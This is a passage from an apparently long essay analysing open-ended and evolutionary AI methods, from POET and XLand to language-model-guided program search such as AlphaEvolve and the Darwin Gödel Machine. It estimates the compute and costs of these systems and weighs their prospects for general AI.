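The 2020 experiments repeated the comparison with direct training and added PPO, which uses gradient descent. The researchers chose 15 hard courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They tried to solve each one directly and with a curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat ground to its full height. Both ES and PPO solved some of the early courses, but neither solved the late ones, even though the budget now included the computation used for transfers into the target's line of ancestors. POET's advantage therefore isn't due only to weaknesses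 in ES.

### What the runs cost

A run of the original POET used 256 cores for about 10 days, or 61,440 core-hours. A run of Enhanced POET used 750 cores for about 12 days, or 216,000 core-hours. At an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, a run cost roughly $2,500 for the original and $8,600 for Enhanced POET. The published experiments cost several times more because they included repeated runs and comparisons with other methods.

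Only a tiny part of this computing went into the neural networks. For the first version, the calculation is:

1. Each network has 24 inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and 4 outputs. That makes 24 × 40 + 40 × 40 + 40 × 4 = 2,720 weights.
2. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the network uses about 5,440 FLOP per simulated step.
3. An attempt at a course lasts up to 2,000 steps and takes up to 1.1 × 10^7 FLOP.
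4. With 512 trials on each of 20 courses for 25,200 iterations, there are about 2.6 × 10^8 attempts.
5. The total is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP.

This is an upper estimate for training, since many attempts end early and a run starts with only one course, but it leaves out transfers. In each of the 19,000 transfer rounds, up to 19 visiting walkers each took an ES step of 512 attempts, for a total of at most 1.8 × 10^8 attempts. Including them raises the total compute to about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. A human brain performs that much computation in about five seconds, using Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

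If each core had a peak speed of 10^11 FLOP/s, which is a generous assumption, 256 cores could perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 10 days. That is more than 4,000 times what the networks used.

| | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores and time | 256 for 10 days | 750 for 12 days |
| Core-hours | 61,440 | 216,000 |
| Active courses | 20 | 40 |
| Iterations | 25,200 | 60,000 |
| Network FLOP, without transfers | 3 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^16 |
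| Hardware ceiling at 10^11 FLOP/s per core | 2 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 |

Most of the difference probably comes from simulating the walker's body and surroundings, along with software overhead and cores running below their top speed. The first run simulated up to 9 × 10^11 steps, or about 4,000 per core per second, so each step took about 250 microseconds. At the assumed top speed, running the network would take 0.05 microseconds of that.

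Sempere's objection to counting only neurons therefore applies to POET, whose environment probably took far more compute than its networks. But a network with a billion weights would need 20,000 microseconds per step on the same core, 80 times as long as everything else combined.

### Harder courses for less computation

Later work created courses of similar difficulty with far less simulation. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also evolves courses but trains a single walker on all of them with PPO. ACCEL favors courses with high "regret", meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the walker's current score. A course that no walker could cross doesn't have such a gap, so ACCEL does not need POET's hand-chosen limits of 50 and 300. The best possible score is unknown in practice, so ACCEL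 estimates regret from the walker's own attempts.

ACCEL ran on a single GPU and used 2.07 billion simulated steps, which Parker-Holder and colleagues estimate is less than 0.5% of POET's total. This fits the calculation above, in which POET's training alone took up to 5 × 10^11 steps. ACCEL replaced both the population of walkers and the training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in steps came from gradient descent.

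POET trains a specialist for each course, whereas ACCEL trains one walker to handle many. In a longer experiment, ACCEL's walker crossed 12% of randomly generated extremely challenging courses. It rarely succeeded on six courses built with the settings of POET's hardest ones, although in nine of ten training runs the walker crossed at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts per course. This test was harder than the one POET's walkers had faced, because each attempt used a new arrangement of obstacles, while a POET walker trains on one fixed arrangement. ACCEL shows that generating hard courses can take much less compute, but it did not reproduce everything POET's specialists could do.

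### What a two-legged walker shows about general AI

POET is an early attempt to invent training tasks automatically, which is one part of Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms. Its experiments support the idea that a search can find useful stepping stones that a person planning a direct route would miss, though every task in them is to move from left to right without falling.

Even within that world, POET did not produce general ability. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one Enhanced POET run on the first 80 courses it had created and solved, and no walker could cross most of them. Walkers generally did poorly on courses created much later than their own, as one would expect, but they also had limited success on earlier ones.

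People also designed much of what natural evolution had to discover, including the walker's body and sensors, the scoring rules and the learning method. The body limits how wide a gap any walker can jump, however long the search runs. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET would eventually run out of obstacle courses that the walker could physically cross. They argue that the algorithm could continue in a richer world, but their experiments don't test this. LLM-POET, one of the later systems listed in the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a language model to generate the environments instead.

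A richer set of tasks would probably need larger networks, which would take much more compute to train than POET's did. A network with a billion weights is about 370,000 times as large as a POET walker's. Running it for as many steps as the first version of POET used in training would take about 10^21 FLOP. If the number of ES trials also had to grow in proportion to the number of weights, as it does in the worst case for training from scratch, the total would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than a typical frontier training run uses, even though the network is far smaller than today's leading language models, and it doesn't include the compute needed to simulate the richer world. Training the agents with gradient descent could avoid much of that increase, but POET would still have to simulate a world with enough in it for them to learn.

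## Could an algorithm that invents its own training tasks produce general AI?

Clune argued in 2019 that an algorithm that invents its own training tasks could produce general AI. He thought such an algorithm would more likely than not be the first to do so, though he was highly uncertain. Since then, agents that train on automatically selected tasks have learned to play games they had never seen, but people still set the limits of the worlds these agents train in. Meanwhile, language models have become far more general by a route that Clune's paper did not discuss.

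### The manual path and the three pillars

Clune calls the usual approach to AI research the manual path. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory modules and methods of exploration, and then someone has to combine them into one machine. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and asks how long it will take to find the right version of each. Combining them would be even harder, because a block that works well with some blocks may not work with others. The successful combinations he cites used around six to thirteen blocks, and he thought the full job might take an effort like the Apollo program.

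His alternative, the AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), leaves as much of this work as possible to learning. His model is computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from data did better than either. An AI-GA would extend this to the learning system itself, through three "pillars":

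- Learned architectures: a search designs the network's wiring.
- Learned learning algorithms: the outer loop improves the way a network learns. One method looks for starting parameters from which gradient descent can quickly learn any task of a given type. Another trains a network with an internal memory on many tasks, until it can learn a new one just by remembering what has happened so far.
- Generated environments: an algorithm creates the worlds and tasks, including the rule for success, in an order that the learner can follow.

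Clune considers the third pillar the hardest. Researchers had worked on the first two for decades but had barely started on the third. Self-play does not replace it, because self-play in Go teaches a program only Go. POET is also limited, because it can produce only obstacle courses. Clune wants a generator that could describe any possible learning environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete".

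One candidate is a neural network that generates training data for a second network. In an early test, the second network learned to read handwritten digits four times as fast as it did from real images, even though the generated images looked nothing like digits. But the researchers chose the target skill in advance and could measure it, which nobody can yet do for general intelligence.

### Clune's position on compute

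Clune rejects the description of AI-GAs as an evolutionary approach, partly because he feared that machine learning researchers would dismiss the idea if they associated it with evolution. The outer loop could be an evolutionary algorithm, but it could also use gradients, so the inefficiency of selection at training networks from scratch is not a direct objection to AI-GAs. But gradients also take a lot of computation here, because the computer often has to calculate through a learner's entire training to find out how to improve it. In 2019 this severely limited how long and complex the tasks could be.

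Jeff Clune predicts that researchers will identify which environments contributed to evolution, and that this will "shave orders of magnitude off the total amount of compute required", so general AI would not need as much computation as evolution used. He doesn't say how many orders of magnitude he expects to save, and he accepts that generating environments may still take orders of magnitude more compute than anyone had in 2019. He also says that the manual path to general AI is more compute-efficient, so a lack of computation favors it. If vastly more compute became available overnight, he would be much more confident that AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) would produce general AI first.

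He favored AI-GAs anyway because they could use almost any amount of compute as it became cheaper, and because he expected the manual path to stall when researchers tried to combine its building blocks. His forecast therefore depends on computing power becoming abundant.

### What should reward the generator?

An algorithm that generates environments needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Rewarding environments that make learners more intelligent would require a measure of intelligence, and even a good measure would be useless early in the search. In an example Clune borrows from Stanley and Lehman, selecting bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would achieve nothing, because they would all fail equally. Later in the search, the measure could be deceptive, as distance to the goal can be in a maze.

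Clune writes that he does not have the answer, but he suggests rewarding environments that meet two conditions:

- Transfer helps: agents from earlier environments learn to do well in the new one faster than agents that start from scratch.
- Learning progress occurs: the agents improve in the new environment, so it is neither too easy nor too hard.

Suppose an experienced walker masters a new course in a million steps, while a beginner needs five million. The course meets both conditions. The first condition rules out memorizing a random password, because earlier experience doesn't help. The second rules out a course the walker can already cross perfectly.

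These conditions still allow an endless supply of trivial tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which Clune co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement teaches the agent something and makes the next one easier, so both conditions hold even though the agent learns nothing very useful. Clune had already raised the related problem of how to make the generated tasks relevant to the real world.

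### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind ran two large experiments with automatically selected tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A task consists of a landscape, a goal for each player and the behavior of the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen.

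The program generates tasks at random and tries each one ten times before deciding whether to train on it. A player's score is the number of time steps, out of 900, in which its goal is met. With the thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, the program would accept a task if:

- the agent never scores more than 450, because otherwise the task is too easy;
- the agent beats a player that moves at random by more than 2 points every time, because otherwise the task is too hard;
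- the random player averages less than 5 points, because otherwise the task takes no skill.

The agents learn by gradient-based reinforcement learning. Selection works at a higher level, where successful agents replace weaker ones and pass on slightly altered thresholds. In one experiment, removing the automatic choice of tasks reduced performance by about 65%.

The final agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, since a single time step of reward was enough, but the tests included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which the agents had played in training. In another test, an agent had to reach a ledge with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes that such behavior often appears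 accidental but occurs consistently.

Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, that takes 46 days on eight of Google's TPUv3 processors. Each processor has a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so one agent used at most 4 × 10^21 FLOP. This estimate leaves out earlier generations and any other machines that ran the simulated world.

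DeepMind's second experiment added a form of learned learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. Its version of XLand has hidden rules, such as one that replaces two objects with a third when the two come close together. AdA gets several attempts at each task and can remember the earlier ones, so it can benefit from experimenting. Its parameters stay fixed during a test, and all the learning takes place in its memory, as in the second method Clune described.

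On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players. The human players solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, something that rarely came up in AdA's training.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of experience at 7.5 steps per simulated second. Training took around five weeks on 64 TPUv3 devices, including a week to train a smaller network that AdA initially imitated. The devices could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, about 1/4,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

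More training might not have improved AdA much. The Adaptive Agents Team reports that AdA was still improving when training stopped, but Hughes and colleagues saw its novelty leveling off and think it would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times the compute. Both can be true if the improvement was slowing. The team's other experiments suggest that the tasks were part of the problem. Increasing the number of available tasks from 200 million to 25 billion improved the scores, especially for the larger of two networks, and a larger network helped less when the environment was too simple.

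### Using language models to choose and write tasks

OMNI uses a language model to filter out dull tasks like the silverware arrangements. It measures learning progress by comparing an agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. It gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which of the remaining tasks a person would find interesting. Tasks the model labels boring get a thousandth of their usual weight when OMNI chooses what to train on next.

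Zhang and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations such as "collect 7 wood" and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. If the interesting and boring tasks showed equal progress, selecting tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones only 14% of training. Perfect labels from the language model would raise this to 99%. In practice, OMNI did better than random selection and learning progress alone in this game and two other simulated worlds.

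Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, whose senior authors include Clune, went further and had language models write the tasks as well:

1. A language model reads about similar tasks that agents have mastered or failed, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward and the test for success. If the code fails to run, it gets up to five chances to fix it.
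3. A further check compares the task with the most similar existing ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An agent that has mastered a similar task trains on the new one by reinforcement learning.
5. If the agent fails, the language model revises the task, for example by removing obstacles.

In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it.

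The evidence that this could continue indefinitely is weak. In their longest run, Faldor and colleagues generated tasks for 200 rounds but trained no agents, assuming instead that agents would succeed at every task. In the run with training that they describe in most detail, agents completed 16 tasks and failed 6. People agreed with the automatic test for success only 72.7% of the time. The number of interesting tasks solved kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to continue, but language models both proposed the tasks and judged which were interesting. Each agent was a specialist, and the paper reports no test of whether any became more generally capable.

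Python can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, so this approach could eventually be Darwin Complete. Faldor and colleagues restricted it to one physics simulator and a robot with only six actions. They also note that using Python's full freedom would require better language models.

### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can also generate tasks for themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write small programming puzzles and solve them, using a Python interpreter to check the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or 0 if it never succeeds. A puzzle that the model solves in one of four attempts earns 0.75, and one that it always solves earns nothing. This reward resembles Clune's second condition because it favors puzzles that are hard but possible.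 The training improved the model's coding and mathematics without any puzzles written by people, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

Neural networks can now generate the worlds too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a 3D world that a person or an agent can explore. DeepMind then tested SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini language model, in some of these worlds. Generating worlds this way avoids programming a simulator, but at its release Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, which is too short for many useful tasks. DeepMind did not state the training compute for either system in its announcements.

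### Is open-endedness necessary?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, as they define the term. A system that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks should also outperform them at making discoveries. But a model that has only learned from a fixed dataset will eventually stop producing anything new to an observer who knows the same data. They conclude that a superhuman system must gather new evidence, as scientists do by experiment. In 2024, they expected that training ever larger models on existing data would soon yield little improvement.

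The weak point of this argument is that it assumes an observer who could learn everything in a language model's training data, which no person could do. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a model may therefore seem open-ended to people, and that it could combine ideas from its prompt in new ways if something outside the model checked the results. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that a model could keep making discoveries forever without new information. But it does not show how soon the discoveries would stop, or that they would stop before the model surpassed people at most tasks.

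Recent progress also does not settle whether their prediction about scaling was right. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning to training on existing text, so today's models do not show what training on that text alone can achieve.

### Plateaus in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life have tried for decades to produce open-ended growth in complexity inside a computer. Most of their evolving systems reach a plateau, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025). Clune attributes the plateau to fixed environments. In most of these systems, the creatures evolve in a world that cannot change, so they eventually have nothing new to adapt to.

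If he is right, generating new environments should prevent the plateau, but so far it seems only to have delayed it. Enhanced POET kept going longer than the original, but its designers expected it to run out of new courses eventually. OMNI-EPIC has far more kinds of task available, but its runs were too short to show whether it would plateau.

Some plateaus may also occur because the simulated world is too small. Michel and colleagues study Flow-Lenia, a simulation in which matter flows across a grid and carries the rules for its own movement. They searched for settings that produced varied behavior, then reran some of them at six grid sizes and seven durations. The larger worlds contained coherent structures too big to fit in the original grid.

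But a simulation can stay active without becoming more complex. Whenever a set of rules increases its share of the matter, one of Michel and colleagues' measures adds the square of that increase to a running total. If two sets of rules keep swapping between 40% and 60%, each swap adds 0.2², or 0.04, so the total would rise forever even though nothing new had appeared.

### The challenge from pretraining

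Clune expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term, but AI-GAs to overtake it eventually. He did not discuss large-scale pretraining on human text as a separate path, and it fits neither of his well. It needs far fewer building blocks than he thought the manual path might require. But unlike in an AI-GA, people design the architecture and the learning algorithm, and human writing takes the place of generated environments.

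The table shows how much of Clune's plan each system carried out.

| System | Architecture | Learning algorithm | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Designed by people | Designed by people | Evolved, but only obstacle courses |
| XLand agents | Designed by people | Designed by people, with some settings tuned by selection | Selected automatically within one game world |
| AdA | Designed by people | Partly learned, in the agent's memory | Selected automatically within a richer version of that world |
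| OMNI-EPIC | Designed by people | Designed by people | Written by language models for one physics simulator |
| Pretrained language models | Designed by people | Mostly designed by people | Predicting human text |

None of these systems learned all three parts. Clune allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, and said that a system that learned everything else from them would be more like an AI-GA. The success of language models supports his broader view that learning with enough compute beats designing the details by hand. But it counts against his expectation that general AI would probably come first from a system that generated its own environments, because text that people had already written was enough for very general abilities.

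AdA used at most a few thousandths of the compute of a frontier language model, so the comparison is not a fair test of learning from scratch. But the newer work on inventing tasks mostly starts from pretrained models. Clune anticipated part of this when he suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, including textbooks and videos. Starting from human knowledge probably saves a great deal of searching, but it weakens his argument that the approach is certain to work because evolution has already done it. Evolution produced intelligence without any human knowledge to learn from, so its success doesn't show that a language model can keep inventing useful tasks once it has exhausted the ideas in its training data.

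## Does using language models to guide evolution make it cheap?

A language model can make an evolutionary search much cheaper by generating sensible changes instead of random ones. Published estimates of the cost of a single run range from about $800 to $22,000. Training the language model takes far more computation than the search, often thousands or even millions of times as much, so the method is cheap only for those who can use a model someone else has already trained.

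### How a language model guides the search

These systems evolve the text of computer programs instead of the parameters of a network. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a typical example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate automatically.
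2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from an archive of scored programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. Easy tests come first, so bad programs rarely reach the expensive ones.
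5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and the loop repeats.

The archive holds a variety of good programs, not just the best one. It uses ideas from MAP-Elites and from "island" models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

Informed edits need far fewer trials than random ones. Suppose an improvement requires five particular words of code in a row, and each position has 1,000 possible words. Random changes would produce it once in 10^15 attempts on average, while a language model that gives each correct word a probability of one half would produce it once in 32. Selection then preserves each improvement as the search continues. If a program needs ten such improvements and each raises the score by itself, finding them one at a time takes about 320 attempts. Writing all ten in a single attempt would succeed only once in 32^10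 tries, or about 10^15.

A language model can also learn more from each trial than evolution strategies (ES) can, because it can use an error message or several separate scores to work out what went wrong. It can also draw on many useful techniques from its training, which random mutation would have to reinvent. But it seldom proposes edits to which it assigns a low probability. If the model would write the right edit only once in a billion attempts, the search loses most of its advantage.

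### From millions of trials to thousands

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, searches for mathematical discoveries by evolving one short function inside a program that a person has written. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) directly compares a language model's edits with random ones. The task was to build a large set of vectors that obey certain rules, and the largest possible set has 3,003 members. With a language model called Codey, two of five runs found a set of that size within about 2.5 million programs. When the researchers replaced Codey with random insertions, deletions and substitutions of operations, every run was still at least 240 members short after more than 50 million programs.

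The researchers had tuned the random mutations with FunSearch's best programs in mind, and they kept having to add operations by hand. Even so, random mutation did better than they expected, which they credit to the rest of FunSearch, especially the human-written program around the evolving function.

AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch and gives them more information. It can edit whole programs hundreds of lines long, and it typically needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that takes 49. The program that discovered this came from 15 successive mutations.

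Evolution guided by a language model can use a lot of compute even when it tests few proposals. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve needs so few proposals that it is feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test each one. At that rate, testing 5,000 proposals would take about 500,000 compute-hours.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number of proposals further. On one of AlphaEvolve's problems, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, the open-source system found a better solution with only 150 proposals. The best program placed the circles in a spiral and then improved their positions with two standard optimization methods.

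ShinkaEvolve rejects near-copies before testing them. It also favors parents that score well but have few offspring, and it learns which of several language models is producing the most useful edits. In the circle-packing tests, each of these features helped. A search that always edited the best program improved quickly at first but then stalled.

Another ShinkaEvolve experiment shows that evaluating candidates can take most of the compute. It ran for 75 generations, evolving a procedure that uses a small language model to solve competition mathematics problems. Testing one candidate meant running it three times on 30 problems, with up to ten model calls per problem each time, so a single test could take 900 calls. With one candidate per generation, the search could have used 67,500 calls to test candidates and only a few to write each one.

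### A coding agent that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, a separate model reads the logs of an agent's failures and describes one improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

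An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where s rises from 0 to 1 with the agent's score and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. This lets the search return to an agent whose changes haven't yet led to higher scores. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents.

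After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens without each part of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (a second coding test) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
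| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the improvement. Self-modification mattered less, since edits by the starting agent brought the SWE-bench score to 39%.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the full version cost more to run. A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. For the same money, those versions could have run for about twice as many iterations. The version without self-modification might not have gained much from this, since its progress had already slowed.

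Most of the money went on evaluation. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents worked well enough to be tested on all 60. That comes to roughly $14,000, or two thirds of the total, before counting the longer tests for the best agents.

The discovered agent also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model. But the best agent from the Polyglot run solved 36.8% of tasks with that model, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6%. Improving the program around a model can help a great deal when the original program was limiting the model, but sometimes there is little left to gain.

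| System | What it evolves | Trials | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | About 2 million | $800 to $1,400 a run |
| AlphaEvolve | Whole programs | Thousands | Can afford 100 compute-hours per trial |
| ShinkaEvolve | Whole programs | 150 for circle packing | Up to 900 model calls to test one mathematics procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | 80 | $22,000 a run |

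### How much does the evolutionary part add?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did worse when their developers removed evolution and showed the model only the starting program each time. None of FunSearch's five runs without evolution found the full set of vectors. A strong language model might still solve many of these problems if it made enough attempts.

Comparisons published in 2026 found less benefit from the evolutionary machinery. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple methods against specialized evolutionary systems on four kinds of problem, with the same budget for each. In one method, the model tries to solve the problem from scratch many times. In the other, the prompt includes a random selection of the model's earlier working programs. On every kind of problem, at least one of the two methods matched or beat a specialized system.

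*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how strong these simple methods are. They did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, and they did worse in the three domains the paper itself tested. But its own method is also simpler than most evolutionary systems.

The size of the budget may explain some of the disagreement. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of iterations per start. On one task, the strategy that ranked last with one start ranked first with forty. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) allowed each method to propose 64 programs for controlling mobile networks. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving.

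Developers often don't check how much evolution adds. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared with random search on the same budget. The existing comparisons cast more doubt on elaborate rules for choosing parents than on the value of building on earlier work, because the second simple method also shows the model its previous programs.

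The quality of the language model matters too. AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model. FunSearch did slightly worse with StarCoder, an open model, than with Codey, and none of its five StarCoder runs found the full set.

### What the 2026 systems add

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns an agent's failures into instructions, and the agents could not change it. This worked for coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself, but getting better at reviewing papers does not have the same benefit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the improvements into one program that can edit both.

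On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had, but they did better outside coding. At predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the typical hyperagent run went from 0% to 71% correct, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so an existing human-designed reviewer, which scored 63%, is a more useful comparison. The uncertainty range for the hyperagents was 59% to 75%, so it is unclear whether they were better than that reviewer.

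The more interesting result is that some skill at making improvements can carry over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them create programs for grading mathematics solutions. The hyperagents produced much better graders within 50 iterations, whereas the typical run with the original improver made no progress. The experiments did not show improvement that keeps accelerating, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the underlying language model never changed.

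*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Some systems also update the language model during the search. TTT-Discover, which *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* discusses, trains the model on experience from the problem it is trying to solve.

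### Counting the computation

FunSearch is the best system for a full account, because its developers estimated what it would take to repeat the vector experiment with StarCoder. Generating 2 million programs would take 15 A100 GPUs and five CPU servers two days. The computation has three parts:

1. Proposals: a language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, which is 3 × 10^10 FLOP for StarCoder's 15 billion parameters. At a guess of 1,000 tokens per program, including the prompt, 2 million programs take 6 × 10^19 FLOP.
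2. Evaluations: the servers run 160 evaluators for two days, or 7,680 hours in total. If each evaluator uses one processor core at 10^11 FLOP/s, the generous speed assumed for POET, this is at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP.
3. Pretraining: StarCoder learned from about a trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

Pretraining therefore took about 1,500 times as much computation as the proposals. It used only about 200 times as much energy, probably because GPUs work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

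The $800 to $1,400 price also covers only one run, and not every run succeeds. On a harder problem, 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record-breaking solution. If each of those runs had cost that much, one success would have taken an average of 35 runs, or $28,000 to $49,000.

ShinkaEvolve can use far more computation for tests than for proposals when each test involves training a model. Lange and colleagues used it to evolve a loss term that spreads work among the many small networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token. Each test trained a model with 82 million active parameters on 2 billion tokens, which takes about 10^18 FLOP, so 30 tests took 3 × 10^19. If a large model with 10^11 active parameters processed 20,000 tokens for each proposal, the proposals took only about 10^17 FLOP in total.

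| Part | FunSearch with StarCoder | ShinkaEvolve, evolving a training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | About 10^17 FLOP |
| Evaluations | At most 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Pretraining | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to about 10^26 FLOP with a current frontier model |

If the model took 10^26 FLOP to train, pretraining would use about 3 million times as much compute as everything else counted for ShinkaEvolve. A developer trains the model only once, and many people use it for other things, so someone who wants a better circle packing can reasonably ignore nearly all of that training. But judging whether evolution could reach general AI with little compute requires counting all of it, because the search depends on abilities the model already has.

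### Who pays for the model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever releases it has already paid for pretraining. A FunSearch user with StarCoder pays for the GPUs and the evaluations but not for the training, which took 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Larger open-weight models have also become available. The largest version of Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion training tokens, took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the same arithmetic.

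The search software is freely available too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The paper also reports good results for the money with open-weight models.

Users of closed models pay for each call, and the price can include part of the training cost. They also need the developer's permission to keep using the model. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve itself, which is generally available on its cloud service, according to Tamulevičius, an engineer at the company. Models with open weights don't require this continued permission, but someone must first decide to release them.

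### When the search improves model training

AlphaEvolve is the clearest measured case of such a search improving the training of language models. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a piece of software used to train Gemini, which made that software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that the search replaced several months of engineering work with days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind (2025) says it replaced weeks of work.

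The two percentages imply that this software took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Still, cutting 1% from a 10^26 FLOP training run frees enough machine time for 10^24 FLOP. A search that tested 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each on an A100 GPU would use at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the saving from one such run.

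The gain is small compared with the overall pace of progress. *GATE* cites a rate of algorithmic improvement of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which saves another 1% about every four days. Many discoveries of this size could add up, but Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. ShinkaEvolve's new loss did consistently better than a widely used one when Lange and colleagues tested it on a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Those tests must have taken more computation than the search, since each used a larger model and about 15 times as many tokens as a search trial.

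### What the search still needs

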